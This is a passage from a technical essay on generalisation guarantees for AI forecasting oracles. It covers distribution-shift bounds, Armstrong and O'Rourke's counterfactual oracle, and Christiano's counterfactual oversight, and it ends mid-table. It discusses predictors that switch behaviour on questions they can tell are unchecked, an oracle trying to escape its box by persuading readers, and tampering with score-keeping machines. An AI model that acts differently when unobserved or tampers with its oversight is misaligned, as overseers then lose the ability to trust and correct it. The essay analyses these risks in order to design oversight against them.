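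New text is harder to tell from training text when less time separates them, because the cues are weaker. For scientific papers posted in February and March 2023, the blind classifier identified only 2.7% of the training papers at a 1% false alarm rate. So a backtest on the first few months after training tests a predictor when changes in vocabulary help it least to tell new questions from familiar ones.

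Later studies have found the same problem elsewhere. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports severe differences between the two sets in most of the recent text and image benchmarks it examined. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026), a classifier using only acoustic features separated the training and test recordings of a well-known speech dataset with an AUC of 0.998. *CheckMIABench* (2026) instead used a cleaned random split of the Pile, in which blind classifiers found no signal. The methods that used the model again had limited success.

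When a blind classifier succeeds, privacy researchers can't treat a high score in the experiment as evidence of what the model remembers. But that success is enough to support premise 2 of the objection to oracles. The predictor has to read the question anyway, so the classifier c can use a cue in the wording just as well as a memory of the training set. The doubt about whether probes detect tests or only their layout doesn't weaken premise 2 either, since layout is enough to separate two sets of questions.

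As a quick check, the department could train a blind, word-counting classifier on part of D and part of D\*, then measure its AUC on the rest. A high AUC would settle premise 2. An AUC near 0.5 would be less conclusive, because a large model can pick up cues that word counts miss, and because sets that look alike on average can still contain a few items that are easy to assign to the correct set. Das and colleagues found such items in a set of image captions that its creators had deliberately matched.

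They recommend random splits because a random draw removes both the obvious cues and those nobody thought to look for. The department can draw randomly among questions whose answers it has or will have in time. It cannot do this with questions that nobody can check, because without correct answers it cannot put any of them into D.

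## How far distinguishability limits the error on new questions

A predictor can treat new questions differently only to the extent that something distinguishes them from the old ones. In learning theory, the accuracy of the best possible classifier for telling new questions from old ones limits how much the predictor's error can rise from D to D\*. This limit is useful when the accuracy is near chance and practically disappears when it is near 100%.

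### The total variation bound

The limit depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between P (the distribution of training questions) and P\* (the distribution of new ones). Take any set A of questions, such as all those that mention an election. A question from P falls in A with one probability and a question from P\* with another. TV is the largest gap that any choice of A can produce:

TV = max over A of | P\*(A) − P(A) |

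It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no question could come from both.

Now suppose that every question has one correct answer, whichever distribution it comes from. The questions that a fixed predictor f gets wrong then form a set, E. The error of f is P(E) on old questions and P\*(E) on new ones. Since E is one of the sets that TV ranges over, the two errors differ by at most TV:

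error on D\* ≤ error on D + TV

Here, "error on D" means the predictor's error on questions from P that it was not trained on. The department estimates this error with its 2,000 test questions.

The link to question classifiers takes one more step. Let c label a question "new" if it falls in A, and test c on balanced data, with half the questions from each distribution. It is right about new questions inside A and old questions outside A, so its accuracy is

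½·P\*(A) + ½·(1 − P(A)) = ½ + ½·(P\*(A) − P(A))

With the best choice of A, this becomes ½ + TV/2. *Mimic and Classify* (2018), a paper on statistical independence tests, lists an equivalent identity as folklore.

If a predictor gets 2% of old questions wrong, and the best classifier for telling new questions from old ones is right 55% of the time, TV is 10 percentage points and the predictor gets at most 12% of the new questions wrong. If the best classifier is right 75% of the time, the limit is 52%. At 99% accuracy, TV is 98 points and the limit is 100%, which every predictor satisfies. That limit is not evidence that the predictor fails, since it may still get only 2% of the new questions wrong.

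The engineers have to weight the old and new questions equally before they convert the classifier's accuracy into TV. The department has 10,000 old questions and 1,000 new ones, so without equal weighting, a classifier that calls every question familiar would be right 91% of the time, even though it can't tell the two groups apart.

No tighter bound holds without further assumptions, because a switching rule reaches this one. Suppose the best set A contains 2% of the old questions and 12% of the new ones. A predictor that answers correctly outside A and wrongly inside it has an error of 2% on D and 12% on D\*. This predictor is the switching rule from the objection, with the best possible c and a rule g that is always wrong.

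The assumption that each question has one correct answer fails for an undated question such as "Is inflation above 3%?" *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) handles this by adding a separate term for how often the correct answers differ. If 15% of the new questions now have a different answer, the limit rises by up to 15 percentage points, even if the wording hasn't changed. The paper's bound also includes twice the TV, which makes it looser than the argument above requires.

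Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a related bound in which TV counts twice. It compares a predictor chosen by training on old questions with the best one available for the new questions. TV counts twice because the shift can make the chosen predictor look better on D than it will be on D\*, and can also make the best one look worse.

### What a trained classifier can estimate

The department can't compute the accuracy of the best possible classifier, but it can train a classifier on part of the two sets and test it on the rest. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn this check into a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. They take equal numbers of examples from each sample, split them at random into training and test sets, and compare the classifier's test accuracy with chance accuracy.

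With 1,000 questions from each set, split evenly between training and testing, the engineers would measure accuracy on 1,000 questions. If the distributions were the same, the number of correct labels would behave like the number of heads in 1,000 coin tosses, so the accuracy would exceed 52.6% only about one time in twenty. According to the paper's formula for the test's power, a classifier with a true accuracy of 55% would exceed that threshold about 94% of the time, but one with a true accuracy of 52% would do so only about 35% of the time. A true accuracy of 52% still allows the error to rise by four points.

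The test uses only the questions, so the department could run it on questions about 2030, or on the tax question whose answer nobody can ever check.

The test gives a lower bound on TV, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves that TV is at least twice any classifier's expected accuracy, minus one. A classifier with 55% accuracy therefore shows that TV is *at least* 10 points, whereas the department wants to know that it is *at most* 10 points. A better classifier might show that TV is much higher. For example, Das and colleagues' WikiMIA results at 5% false alarms imply a TV of at least 47 points from their date rule (52 − 5), but at least 90 from their word-counting classifier (95 − 5).

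Even a good classifier can appear to fail if the engineers choose a poor cut-off for its scores. Suppose it gives every old question a score of 0.6 and every new one a score of 0.7. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, it labels every question as new and is right half the time, but a cut-off of 0.65 would separate the two groups perfectly. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) warns that a cut-off of one half can be far from the best choice, and uses the cut-off that maximizes the sum of the accuracies on the two groups, after an adjustment for sampling error.

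A classifier can also tell two sets apart by a difference that is irrelevant to the answers. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used their test to compare photographs of bedrooms and faces with artificial images from neural networks. When the classifier worked directly on pixels, it separated them almost perfectly, however good or bad the artificial images looked, because those images contained faint checkerboard patterns. When the classifier instead used features from another network trained on natural photographs, the test could rank the image generators by quality. TV counts every difference between two sets, including checkerboards, so it can be close to 1 even when nothing relevant to the answers has changed.

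### A bound for a limited class of predictors

Ben-David and colleagues also argue that TV is too strict, and add that nobody can estimate it accurately from a finite sample of an arbitrary distribution. They instead count only the differences that could affect the predictors under consideration.

Let H be the class of predictors that the training method could return, for example all those that add up weights for the words in a question. Any two predictors h and h′ in H disagree on some set of questions. The HΔH-divergence, written d below, measures how much the size of such a set can differ between old and new questions:

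½·d = max over h, h′ in H of | P\*(h and h′ disagree) − P(h and h′ disagree) |

Half the divergence can't exceed TV, because it is the same kind of maximum over fewer sets. The other new quantity, λ, is the smallest total error that any single predictor in H achieves on the two distributions together:

λ = min over h in H of ( error of h on D + error of h on D\* )

A small λ means that some rule in H works for both old and new questions. The bound, for every f in H, is

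error on D\* ≤ error on D + ½·d + λ

To see why, let h\* be the predictor that achieves λ. If f gets a new question wrong, then either h\* gets it wrong too, or f and h\* disagree about it. The rate at which both are wrong is at most h\*'s error rate on D\*. The disagreement rate is at most ½·d higher on new questions than on old ones. On old questions, f and h\* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates on D. Adding these quantities gives the bound.

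Suppose f gets 2% of old questions wrong, half the divergence is five points, and the best joint rule gets 1% of old questions and 2% of new ones wrong. Then λ is 1 + 2 = 3 points, and f gets at most 2 + 5 + 3 = 10% of new questions wrong. The bound is weaker for forecasting, where even the best rule often errs. If f is wrong 20% of the time on D, and the best joint rule is wrong 18% of the time on D and 22% on D\*, then λ is 40 points. With the same divergence, the limit is 20 + 5 + 40 = 65%, which is higher than the 50% error rate of a coin flip. If TV were also five points, the simpler bound would give 20 + 5 = 25%, so the more refined bound is not always tighter.

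The engineers can estimate the divergence with a two-sample test in which the classifier has a particular form. It must label a question "new" exactly when two chosen predictors from H disagree (or exactly when they agree). If the best such classifier has a balanced accuracy of a, then ½·d = 2a − 1, the same conversion as for TV. Unlike TV, the divergence measured in a sample approaches the true one as the sample grows, provided that H has a finite VC dimension. (This is the largest number of questions for which H contains a predictor for every possible pattern of answers.)

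Ben-David and colleagues tried a simpler approximation on Amazon reviews of clothing, books, DVDs, kitchenware and electronics. The task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones after training mostly on reviews of a different kind of product. They estimated the distance between two kinds of product by training a word-based linear classifier to tell their reviews apart. Training on more distant products led to more errors, as the theory predicts.

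The numbers were too large to serve as guarantees. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance from clothing was by itself well above one half. The linear classifiers had a VC dimension of 1,601, and each product had 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews. With 5,000 reviews of each kind, the bound's allowance for sampling error is almost 10, on a scale where 1 means every answer is wrong. Reducing it to five percentage points would take about 400 million reviews of each kind. The researchers say they had far too little data for meaningful values and wanted to test the principles behind the bound.

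They also point out that their estimate of the divergence is too low by construction, but the bound requires an estimate that is not too low. Finding the best linear classifier is computationally intractable in general, so a trained one may miss part of the difference.

λ is a harder problem, because nobody can estimate it without correct answers to new questions. For the reviews, the researchers argued that λ was negligible, since words of praise are much the same for a saucepan as for a novel. An economist might argue in the same way that some rule forecasts unemployment well in both 2019 and 2028. But that is a claim about the economy, and no comparison of question texts can support it. As *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes, making the two sets more alike may not help if no predictor does well on both.

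These results are for yes-or-no questions. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) generalises the divergence to other measures of error, which are needed for an oracle that gives probabilities or longer answers. In that version, a small divergence means that if one predictor is clearly better than another on old questions, it will not be much worse on new ones.

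### When people can check the answers efficiently

Both bounds so far allow for classifiers that no computer, and so no real predictor, could run in a reasonable time. A guarantee for real predictors should therefore depend only on efficient classifiers. Such a guarantee exists for questions whose answers are easy to check, and the argument here derives it from the definitions above. The nearest published statement is in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, where selecting the checked questions at random ensures that training and test data have no "noticeable difference", so good behaviour carries over.

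Suppose an efficient checker v takes a question and a proposed answer, and returns "right" or "wrong" without error. Combine it with the predictor to get a question classifier:

c(x) = "new" if v(x, f(x)) = "wrong"

c(x) = "familiar" otherwise

This classifier labels as new exactly the questions that f gets wrong. Its accuracy on balanced data is therefore

½ + ½·(error on D\* − error on D)

If the error rises from 2% on D to 40% on D\*, the predictor and checker together form a question classifier with 69% accuracy. So if no efficient classifier is right more than 55% of the time, the error on D\* is at most 10 points higher than on D. "Efficient" classifiers must include those that run the predictor and the checker. If checking an answer takes an expert an hour, the 55% limit must also hold for classifiers that use an hour of an expert's time.

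This can give a guarantee even when TV is almost 1. A pseudorandom generator, for example, is a program that stretches a short random key into a longer string that looks random. One that turns 128 random bits into 200 can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings. Its output therefore differs almost completely from truly random strings, and a classifier with unlimited time could list every output and recognise them. But if the generator is good, cryptographers believe that no efficient program can do noticeably better than guessing.

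Suppose D consists of truly random 200-bit numbers and D\* of the generator's outputs, and the oracle has to split each number into its prime factors. Anyone can check an answer quickly by multiplying the factors and testing whether each is prime. If the oracle succeeded much more often on random numbers than on the generator's, checking its answers would tell the two apart and so break the generator. Its success rate must therefore be nearly the same on both.

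The question about the same strings could instead be "Could this generator have produced this string?" Each string then has one correct answer, which is no for practically every string in D and yes for every string in D\*. An oracle that always answers "no" has an error of almost 0% on D and 100% on D\*, even though no efficient classifier can tell the two sets apart.

The argument fails here at the step that builds c. The questions the oracle gets wrong still form a set E, and P\*(E) is still far larger than P(E). But nobody can efficiently decide whether a given string belongs to E, since checking the answer would require recognising the generator's output. Without v, the oracle's errors don't yield an efficient classifier, so the absence of such a classifier no longer limits those errors.

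The oracle in this example doesn't switch rules. If no efficient classifier can tell new questions from old ones, an efficient predictor can't change its behaviour between them in any way that an efficient program could detect. It must answer "yes" about as often on new questions as on old ones, write answers of about the same length, and flatter its readers about as much, if an efficient program can measure flattery. Correctness carries over only if an efficient program can detect it too.

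How useful the argument is to the department therefore depends on which answers the department can check, and when. It can immediately check answers to a question such as "Find a budget that meets these twelve constraints". A forecast for December 2027 has no checker until early 2028. Before then, the questions could look just like old ones even though the economy has changed the answers. Once the outcomes are known, a classifier can use them to check the forecast, but it then has information that the predictor and every classifier in 2027 lacked. The question about the tax reform will never have a checker.

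A fallible checker limits only how many answers it rejects. If human judges reject 2% of the answers on D, and no classifier in a class that includes these judges can tell D from D\* with more than 55% accuracy, the judges will reject at most 12% of the answers on D\*. Any number of the answers they accept could still be wrong. An oracle that answers by simulating a human would pass this test easily.

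The engineers also cannot establish by experiment that every efficient classifier fails, because one they haven't tried may work. They have to either assume that all efficient classifiers fail, as cryptographers do, or collect the data in a way that ensures it, such as random selection.

### Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

A better learning algorithm might seem able to make up for a weak bound, especially if it can study the new questions in advance. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked when any algorithm could do this. Their learner receives old questions with answers and new questions without answers, and may use both in any way it likes. They considered three assumptions:

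- **Covariate shift:** the mix of questions changes, but the same question always has the same answer (or the same probability of each answer).
- **Small divergence:** the HΔH-divergence between old and new questions is small.
- **A good joint rule:** λ is small, so some predictor in H does well on both.

By the bound above, small divergence and a good joint rule are together enough to keep the error on new questions low. The new theorems show that covariate shift can't replace either of them. If covariate shift holds but only one of the other two conditions does, there are cases in which every learner, with any amount of data, has at least an even chance of getting half or more of the new questions wrong.

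One of their examples shows how this can happen when the divergence is tiny. The possible questions are numbered along a line. The old questions are the odd numbers, all with the answer "no", and the new questions are the even numbers, all with the answer "yes". H contains only threshold rules, which say "yes" below some point on the line and "no" from there on. Two threshold rules disagree on an interval, and any interval contains almost equal shares of the odd and even numbers, so the divergence is close to zero. The rule "always no" is perfect on the old questions and wrong on all the new ones.

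Checking whether each question is odd or even would separate the two sets, so TV is 1 and the example doesn't contradict the total variation bound. The example has the same structure as the question about the random generator, with threshold rules in place of efficient programs. In both cases, the classifiers in the limited class can't recognise the questions on which the predictor fails.

To extend this to every learner, the proof adds a second possible world in which the answer to the even-numbered questions is "no". The old questions, their answers and the new questions are the same in both worlds. Whatever a learner predicts, its error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them. The proof uses the world in which that learner does worse.

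The department would face a similar problem if it gave more weight to the old questions that most resemble the new ones. Suppose it uses a rule that can only say "yes" up to some date and "no" afterwards. In D, the correct answer is "yes" for years, then "no" for two months in 2025, then "yes" for the last month. The rule that makes the fewest mistakes on D switches to "no" at the start of those two months and gets the last month wrong. Now suppose the new questions most resemble those from the last month. If their answer is still "yes", this rule gets them all wrong, and extra weight on the last month corrects it. But if the answer has gone back to "no", the rule was already right, and the extra weight makes it wrong. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* contains a pair of cases with this structure, and the learner can't tell from the old questions and answers which case it is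 in.

Engineers might instead train the predictor so that old and new questions produce similar internal features, which would remove the cue that later layers need to switch behavior on new questions. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the features match and the error on old questions is low, but the predictor still fails on new ones because the relation between features and answers differs between the two sets.

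Collecting more unlabelled questions is not a general solution either. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* that the amount of data required can grow without limit as the number of possible questions grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the new questions and the familiar ones are related. They also find some settings in which most of that data can be unlabelled new questions, which are often much cheaper to collect.

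Like the no-free-lunch theorems, all of these results are about the worst case, so they rule out a guarantee of success but don't predict failure. They also apply only to learners trained without answers to new questions. Such answers can quickly become more valuable than the old data. *A theory of learning from different domains* gives a formula for combining old and new data. For a linear classifier with 1,600 features and a fairly large divergence between the two, the formula implies that the learner should ignore the old data, even an infinite amount of it, once it has more than about 3,130 labelled new examples.

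### A date stamp that changes nothing

Suppose every question to the oracle begins with the date it was asked. An old question might read "14 March 2025. How much tax is due on an income of 40,000 at a flat rate of 20%?" A new one might differ only in the date, 14 March 2028. Suppose also that incomes and rates follow the same distribution in both sets. A classifier can then tell old questions from new ones perfectly by reading the date, so TV is 1 and the total variation bound allows any error rate on the new questions.

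But the answer is 8,000 in both years, because the question states everything that determines the answer. A predictor that ignores the date and gets 2% of the old questions wrong will also get 2% of the new ones wrong.

The bound for a limited class can reflect this. If no predictor in H uses the date, any two of them disagree equally often on old and new questions, and the divergence is zero. *A theory of learning from different domains* explains that questions found in only one of the sets increase the divergence only if predictors in H disagree about them. But a language model can read dates, so its H also contains predictors that calculate the tax correctly until 2026 and give nonsense afterwards. Two predictors that agree before 2026 and disagree on every later question bring half the divergence back to 1. Whether the model has learned one of the bad predictors depends on what its training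 favours, which the divergence does not measure.

The department can restore the guarantee by deleting the date before giving the question to the predictor. If the best classifier for telling new questions from old ones were right 55% of the time on the remaining text, a predictor with a 2% error on old questions would again have an error of at most 12% on new ones. This works for the tax calculation because the date doesn't affect the answer, but it would not work for "Will unemployment be above 6% in December 2027?", which has no definite answer without the date.

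## Designs that make the new questions a random sample of the checked ones

The department can't delete the date from a forecasting question, but it can stop the date from revealing which answers will be checked. It lets the predictor answer all the new questions, then randomly chooses which answers somebody will check and use for training. Questions about 2028 are then as common among the checked questions as among the rest.

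Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle and alignment researcher Paul Christiano's counterfactual oversight both work this way. They turn questions that people can check later into questions withheld at random, where the objection is weakest.

### The counterfactual oracle, step by step

Armstrong and O'Rourke were trying to solve a different problem, which is that some forecasts change the thing they forecast. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives the example of a highly trusted oracle that predicts stock prices. If it predicts a rise, people buy and prices rise, and if it predicts a fall, people sell and prices fall. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts therefore has an incentive to choose self-fulfilling ones.

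Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst about such an oracle. It is arbitrarily intelligent, it wants to escape its box, and at least one of its possible answers would persuade the readers to let it out. Their design removes any reward for influencing readers. Suppose the department asks what the unemployment rate will be in December 2027:

1. The oracle gives a number, o, and a computer stores it where nobody can see it.
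2. A random device decides, with a small probability such as 1%, that an erasure happens.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the system shuts it down. Only then do officials read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, no person ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the real figure, F, and rewards the oracle according to how close o came to it.

As a formula, the reward is

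R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is the scoring rule. An answer that would talk the officials into releasing the oracle earns nothing. When they read it, the reward is already fixed at zero, and when the reward is still open, they never read it.

The scoring rule has to be proper, which means the oracle maximises its expected score by giving the expected value of F. The negative squared error, −(F − o)², has this property. Suppose that, if nobody reads the forecast, unemployment will be 5% with probability three quarters and 7% with probability one quarter. The expected value is 5.5%. Answering 5.5 gives an expected squared error of 0.75, compared with 1 for answering 5 and 3 for answering 7.

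Since the oracle earns reward only in erased rounds, its best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given that an erasure happens. Nobody reads the answer in those rounds, so it can't influence F. The oracle therefore forecasts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast.

The same idea works for questions such as "Who will win the election?" The oracle names a candidate and gives a probability that the candidate will win. The system scores that probability with a proper rule that also gives a higher average reward for likelier candidates. Under one such rule, the expected reward for an honest probability is its square. Naming a candidate with a 50% chance then gets an average reward of 0.25, and naming one with a 30% chance gets 0.09, so the oracle gets the highest expected reward by naming the favourite.

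### What ordinary retraining does instead

Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, reports that Christiano asked him whether the design needed rewards or whether a simple sequence predictor would do. Armstrong concluded that the design didn't need rewards and that such a predictor could keep the counterfactual part.

The counterfactual part still matters for a predictor that has no goals and only fits past data. In the experiment with 26 fictional companies, a company's profit after publication was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. If the engineers add that result to the data and the predictor then forecasts 7.8, the profit becomes 8.88. Repeating the process raises the profit to about 9.53, and so on up to 10.5, where it stops because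 a forecast of 10.5 produces a profit of exactly 10.5. The predictor ends up with a self-confirming forecast although nothing in its training rewarded manipulation.

When several forecasts can confirm themselves, as with stock prices, chance patterns in the early data may determine which one the predictor settles on. If the first few forecasts of a rise happened to be made on Mondays and the first few forecasts of a fall on Tuesdays, the predictor might learn to predict rises on Mondays and falls on Tuesdays. Investors who trusted these forecasts would then make them come true by trading on them.

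The engineers could prevent the drift by freezing the dataset, as in the Scientist AI design. But every question in use would then be new, and the predictor would learn from none of them. The counterfactual oracle keeps learning from new questions, but only from those whose outcomes its forecasts did not affect. For the company in the example, it would keep forecasting 6.

In Armstrong's version without rewards, the predictor works from a history of its own predictions and the observations that followed. After each erased prediction, the system adds a special message, e, to the history. To make a new forecast, the predictor always estimates the next observation as if e had just appeared. The design requires that, after an erasure, the prediction makes no difference to what happens next:

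P(o | h, e, p) = P(o | h, e, p′)

Here o is the next observation, h is the history, and p and p′ are any two predictions the oracle could make. Since the predictor always assumes an erasure, its task is the same whether or not people will read its answer.

Armstrong adds that running the predictor both with and without e would show how far a published forecast could move the outcome. For the company above, the two figures would be 6 and 10.5.

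The drawback is that the oracle answers a slightly different question: what would happen if nobody read its answer. Drawing lots makes the questions in read and erased rounds alike, but reading an answer can change the correct answer. If the department reads a forecast of high unemployment and responds with a job programme, the forecast will turn out wrong. Questions such as how much tax is due on a given income don't have this problem.

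### Why the question classifier finds nothing

*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* applies the same random choice to answers that people have to judge. Suppose a tax office uses an oracle to decide which rule applies to each case, and an expert needs an hour to check one answer. The office has enough expert time to check 1% of the answers. It picks them at random after the oracle has answered, has experts label those cases, and trains the oracle on the labels while the oracle stays in use.

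Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, points out that this is Armstrong's design in machine learning terms. "Erasure" means that the system has selected the current question for training. Dai lists supervised training, continual learning and random selection as the essential features. The labels must also be independent of the oracle, so the experts may see the question but not the oracle's answer.

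Random selection defeats the question classifier for a simple reason. Every answered question has the same chance of a check, whatever it says and whatever the predictor computed about it. So for any classifier c,

P( c = "new" | checked ) = P( c = "new" | unchecked )

The total variation distance between checked and unchecked questions is zero, so no classifier can separate them better than chance, even with unlimited computing power. The predictor can still tell 2028 from 2025 by the date, but this no longer helps a switching rule, because the random draw puts 2028 questions in both groups. If the rule reverses a forecaster's answers after 2025 and so gets only 20% of the 2028 questions right, it will also get about 20% of the checked 2028 questions right.

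This argument doesn't rely on any of the assumptions behind the bounds for a fixed dataset, such as a good joint rule or a limited class of predictors. The questions don't have to come from one stable distribution, because the randomness comes from the lottery.

The margin of error, which Hoeffding's inequality gives at 95% confidence, still depends on the number of checks. A tax office that checks 1% of a million cases has 10,000 checked answers and a margin of about 1.4 percentage points. If the department checks 1% of its 1,000 forecasts, it has ten checked answers and a margin of 43 points. It would have to check about 100 forecasts to reduce the margin to 14 points, and with erasure, officials would never see those 100. If nobody's actions affect the outcomes, the department can skip erasure and score all 1,000 forecasts as the results come in.

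The lottery that decides which answers to check should come after the oracle has answered, because an earlier decision can leave traces that the oracle could detect. For example, an expert's label might already be in a database that the oracle can search, or the clerks might enter the selected cases in a different format. The selection also must not depend on the answer. If the experts check only answers that look suspicious, a wrong answer that looks convincing will go unchecked.

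Christiano expects that less demanding measures will be enough in most cases, and would be surprised if anyone needed a cryptographic random number generator for this. He values the design as a model for extreme cases. If a nearly perfect and fairly undemanding solution exists, people will probably find a workable one.

### How many bad answers get through

Random checks reveal a common failure, but not at once. Suppose the government introduces a new tax credit, the oracle gets every question about it wrong, and the office receives 500 such questions. With 1% of answers checked, the chance that all 500 escape is

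0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7%. But on average the first check comes at the hundredth bad answer, by which time 99 taxpayers have received wrong advice. With 10% of answers checked, the average falls to nine, at ten times the cost in experts' time.

Rare failures are a bigger problem. A predictor could give a disastrous answer once in every 10,000 questions, either at random or in response to some unusual combination of words. It doesn't need to know whether anyone will check. The chance that it gets through 1,000 training answers without a failure is

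0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

The chance that it then fails at least once in 10,000 uses is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the office would need about 30,000 checked answers with no failures. If it checks 1% of answers, the oracle would have to answer about three million questions first.

Random selection therefore gives a guarantee about average quality, and whether that is enough depends on the stakes. *Low stakes alignment* defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Advice about a tax credit fits this description fairly well, since the office can correct a wrong letter, but advice on whether a dam will hold does not.

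When the stakes are high, someone would have to find the rare failures in advance. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains that current methods for estimating how likely such failures are rely on finding inputs that make the system behave catastrophically, and there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly.

### Leaks, delays and other oracles

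All these figures assume the predictor can't guess which answers somebody will check. Suppose a flaw in the office's software gives cases from one regional branch a 1 in 10,000 chance of being checked instead of 1 in 100. If the predictor fails on 500 cases from that branch, there is a 95% chance that none of them will be checked.

The department could create a much worse leak without noticing if it checked only forecasts that resolve within a year, to get quick results. A question about 2030 would then have no chance of being selected. The predictor can recognise such questions by their date, so the original objection fully applies to them. The department could include them in the lottery, but it would have to wait until 2030 or later for the scores.

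An oracle might also tamper with its scores. Dai first argued that an oracle could not cheat if only a simple, secure program ever saw its erased answers. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that the program runs on a physical machine, which the oracle might find a way to influence. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, doesn't optimise for tampering. He thought the problem was best studied together with the general question of which objectives a trained system ends up with. Dai explained that training might produce an oracle that tries to be accurate or one that tries to make the machine report a good score. Both give the same answers in every training round without tampering, so engineers can't tell from the answers alone which one they have.

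Dai also describes a case in which the scoring works as intended. An oracle that tries to match its future labels might predict that a hostile government or another AI will control those labels by the time they arrive. The answer that suits the hostile party would then score best.

After a distribution shift, the engineers can use the lottery to measure how badly the predictor is doing, but the predictor still has to learn to answer the new questions. If it needs 200 labelled examples to learn the new tax credit and the office checks 1% of questions, the office will have to answer about 20,000 questions about the credit. For forecasts, the office also has to wait for the outcomes. Dai warns that an oracle built with current techniques might perform very badly while it adjusts, possibly in a malign way.

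*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* gives a more optimistic view of capable learners. It describes one that treats its data as a sequence and can anticipate trends, so it doesn't have to repeat what worked in the past. If such a learner has human-level ability, it is unlikely to behave badly in *predictable* ways because of spurious correlations, since it could predict the failure too.

Other oracles can undo the protection against self-confirming forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle might expect this and forecast a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

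The problem also arises if two firms each run a counterfactual oracle and separately choose at random which forecasts to erase. Suppose both forecast the profit of the company that would earn 6 if no forecast were published, and each erases 1% of its forecasts. When one firm erases its forecast, investors can nearly always read the other's, so each oracle learns from profits that the other has influenced. If investors respond to one published forecast as they did in the experiment, both oracles settle at about 10.4, close to the self-confirming value of 10.5. The firms could prevent this by sharing one lottery, so that they always erase their forecasts together.

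### When the overseers have to leave

Counterfactual oversight also requires people who can judge the answers to be available for as long as the oracle is in use. Christiano's *Synthesizing training data* considers whether they could do their work in advance. In its simplified setting, people train the system each morning, and it then works alone for the rest of the day.

The system may still be able to distinguish today's questions from yesterday's, even if yesterday's are labeled in the morning and stamped with today's date. Today's questions may contain other signs of the date, such as a newspaper headline, that the system has never seen in training.

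The first remedy is a classifier, which the essay calls the distinguisher. It learns to separate training questions from real ones using examples of both from previous days, weighted equally. If it assigns a probability above 99% that a question could not have come from training, the system refuses to answer and warns the user.

If the distinguisher's probabilities are correct, a question that passes that threshold is at most 99 times as likely in real use as in training. So the share of real questions that pass *and* get a wrong answer is at most 99 times the error rate in training. If the system gets one training question in 10,000 wrong, this share is below 1%. If it gets 2% wrong, as in some earlier examples, the limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

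The distinguisher may also refuse far too often, since anything that shows a calendar would reveal the date. The essay therefore adds a synthesizer, which writes artificial questions for people to label each morning. It scores well when the distinguisher classifies its questions as real. The distinguisher also trains on these questions, so crude imitations soon stop working. If the synthesizer succeeds, the morning's training questions will look like the afternoon's new ones.

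Some details are too hard for the synthesizer to imitate. The essay's example is the cryptographic signature on a daily message from the pope, which nobody can forge. Another system, the censor, would remove such details from real questions before they reach the predictor. It would remove only enough for the distinguisher to assign at least a 1% probability that the question came from training. The synthesizer could then leave the signature out of its own questions too.

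Christiano doesn't think the scheme is very good, but it persuades him that nothing rules out a solution in principle. The main uncertainty is whether the synthesizer can anticipate future questions well enough. This seems possible for the tax office, because next month's cases will resemble last month's and experts can label an invented case as easily as a real one. The scheme doesn't help with the department's forecasts, because although someone could write plausible questions about 2030 today, nobody could label them with the right answers.

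### Learning the prior

People can give their best forecasts on questions about 2030, even though they can't supply the right answers. Another of Christiano's proposals, learning the prior, builds on this. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version.

If D were small, the department could hire people to study all of it and then forecast 100 questions chosen at random from the 1,000 in D\*. A network would learn to imitate their forecasts and then forecast the other 900. Because the 100 were chosen at random, the network would only have to generalise to i.i.d. questions. The people would do the reasoning that leads from 2025 to 2028.

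That doesn't work if D contains more than anybody could study. The proposal replaces it with a text, Z, which contains the lessons of D in a form that people can use. The best text is the one that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

where Prior(Z) is how plausible people find the text before they see the data, and P(y | x, Z) is how likely they would think answer y to question x if they took Z as true. The sum runs over all questions and answers in D. The procedure has four steps:

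1. People judge how plausible various texts are, and how likely various answers are given each text. Networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgment.
2. A computer uses these networks to search for the text with the highest total. When the search reaches new kinds of text, people judge some of those too, and the networks train on the new judgments.
3. People read the winning text, Z\*, and use it to answer a random sample of D\*.
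4. Another network learns to imitate those answers and then answers the rest of D\*.

Barnes's example is a set of labelled photographs of dogs in which every husky stands on snow. In the new photographs, some huskies stand on grass. A network could learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that a photograph with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. Both rules fit the labelled photographs equally well. People find the first rule far more plausible, even if they have never heard of huskies, but nothing in the design of a network clearly favours it.

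With invented numbers, the search might compare three texts like this:

| Text Z | log₂ Prior(Z) | log₂ likelihood of D | Total |
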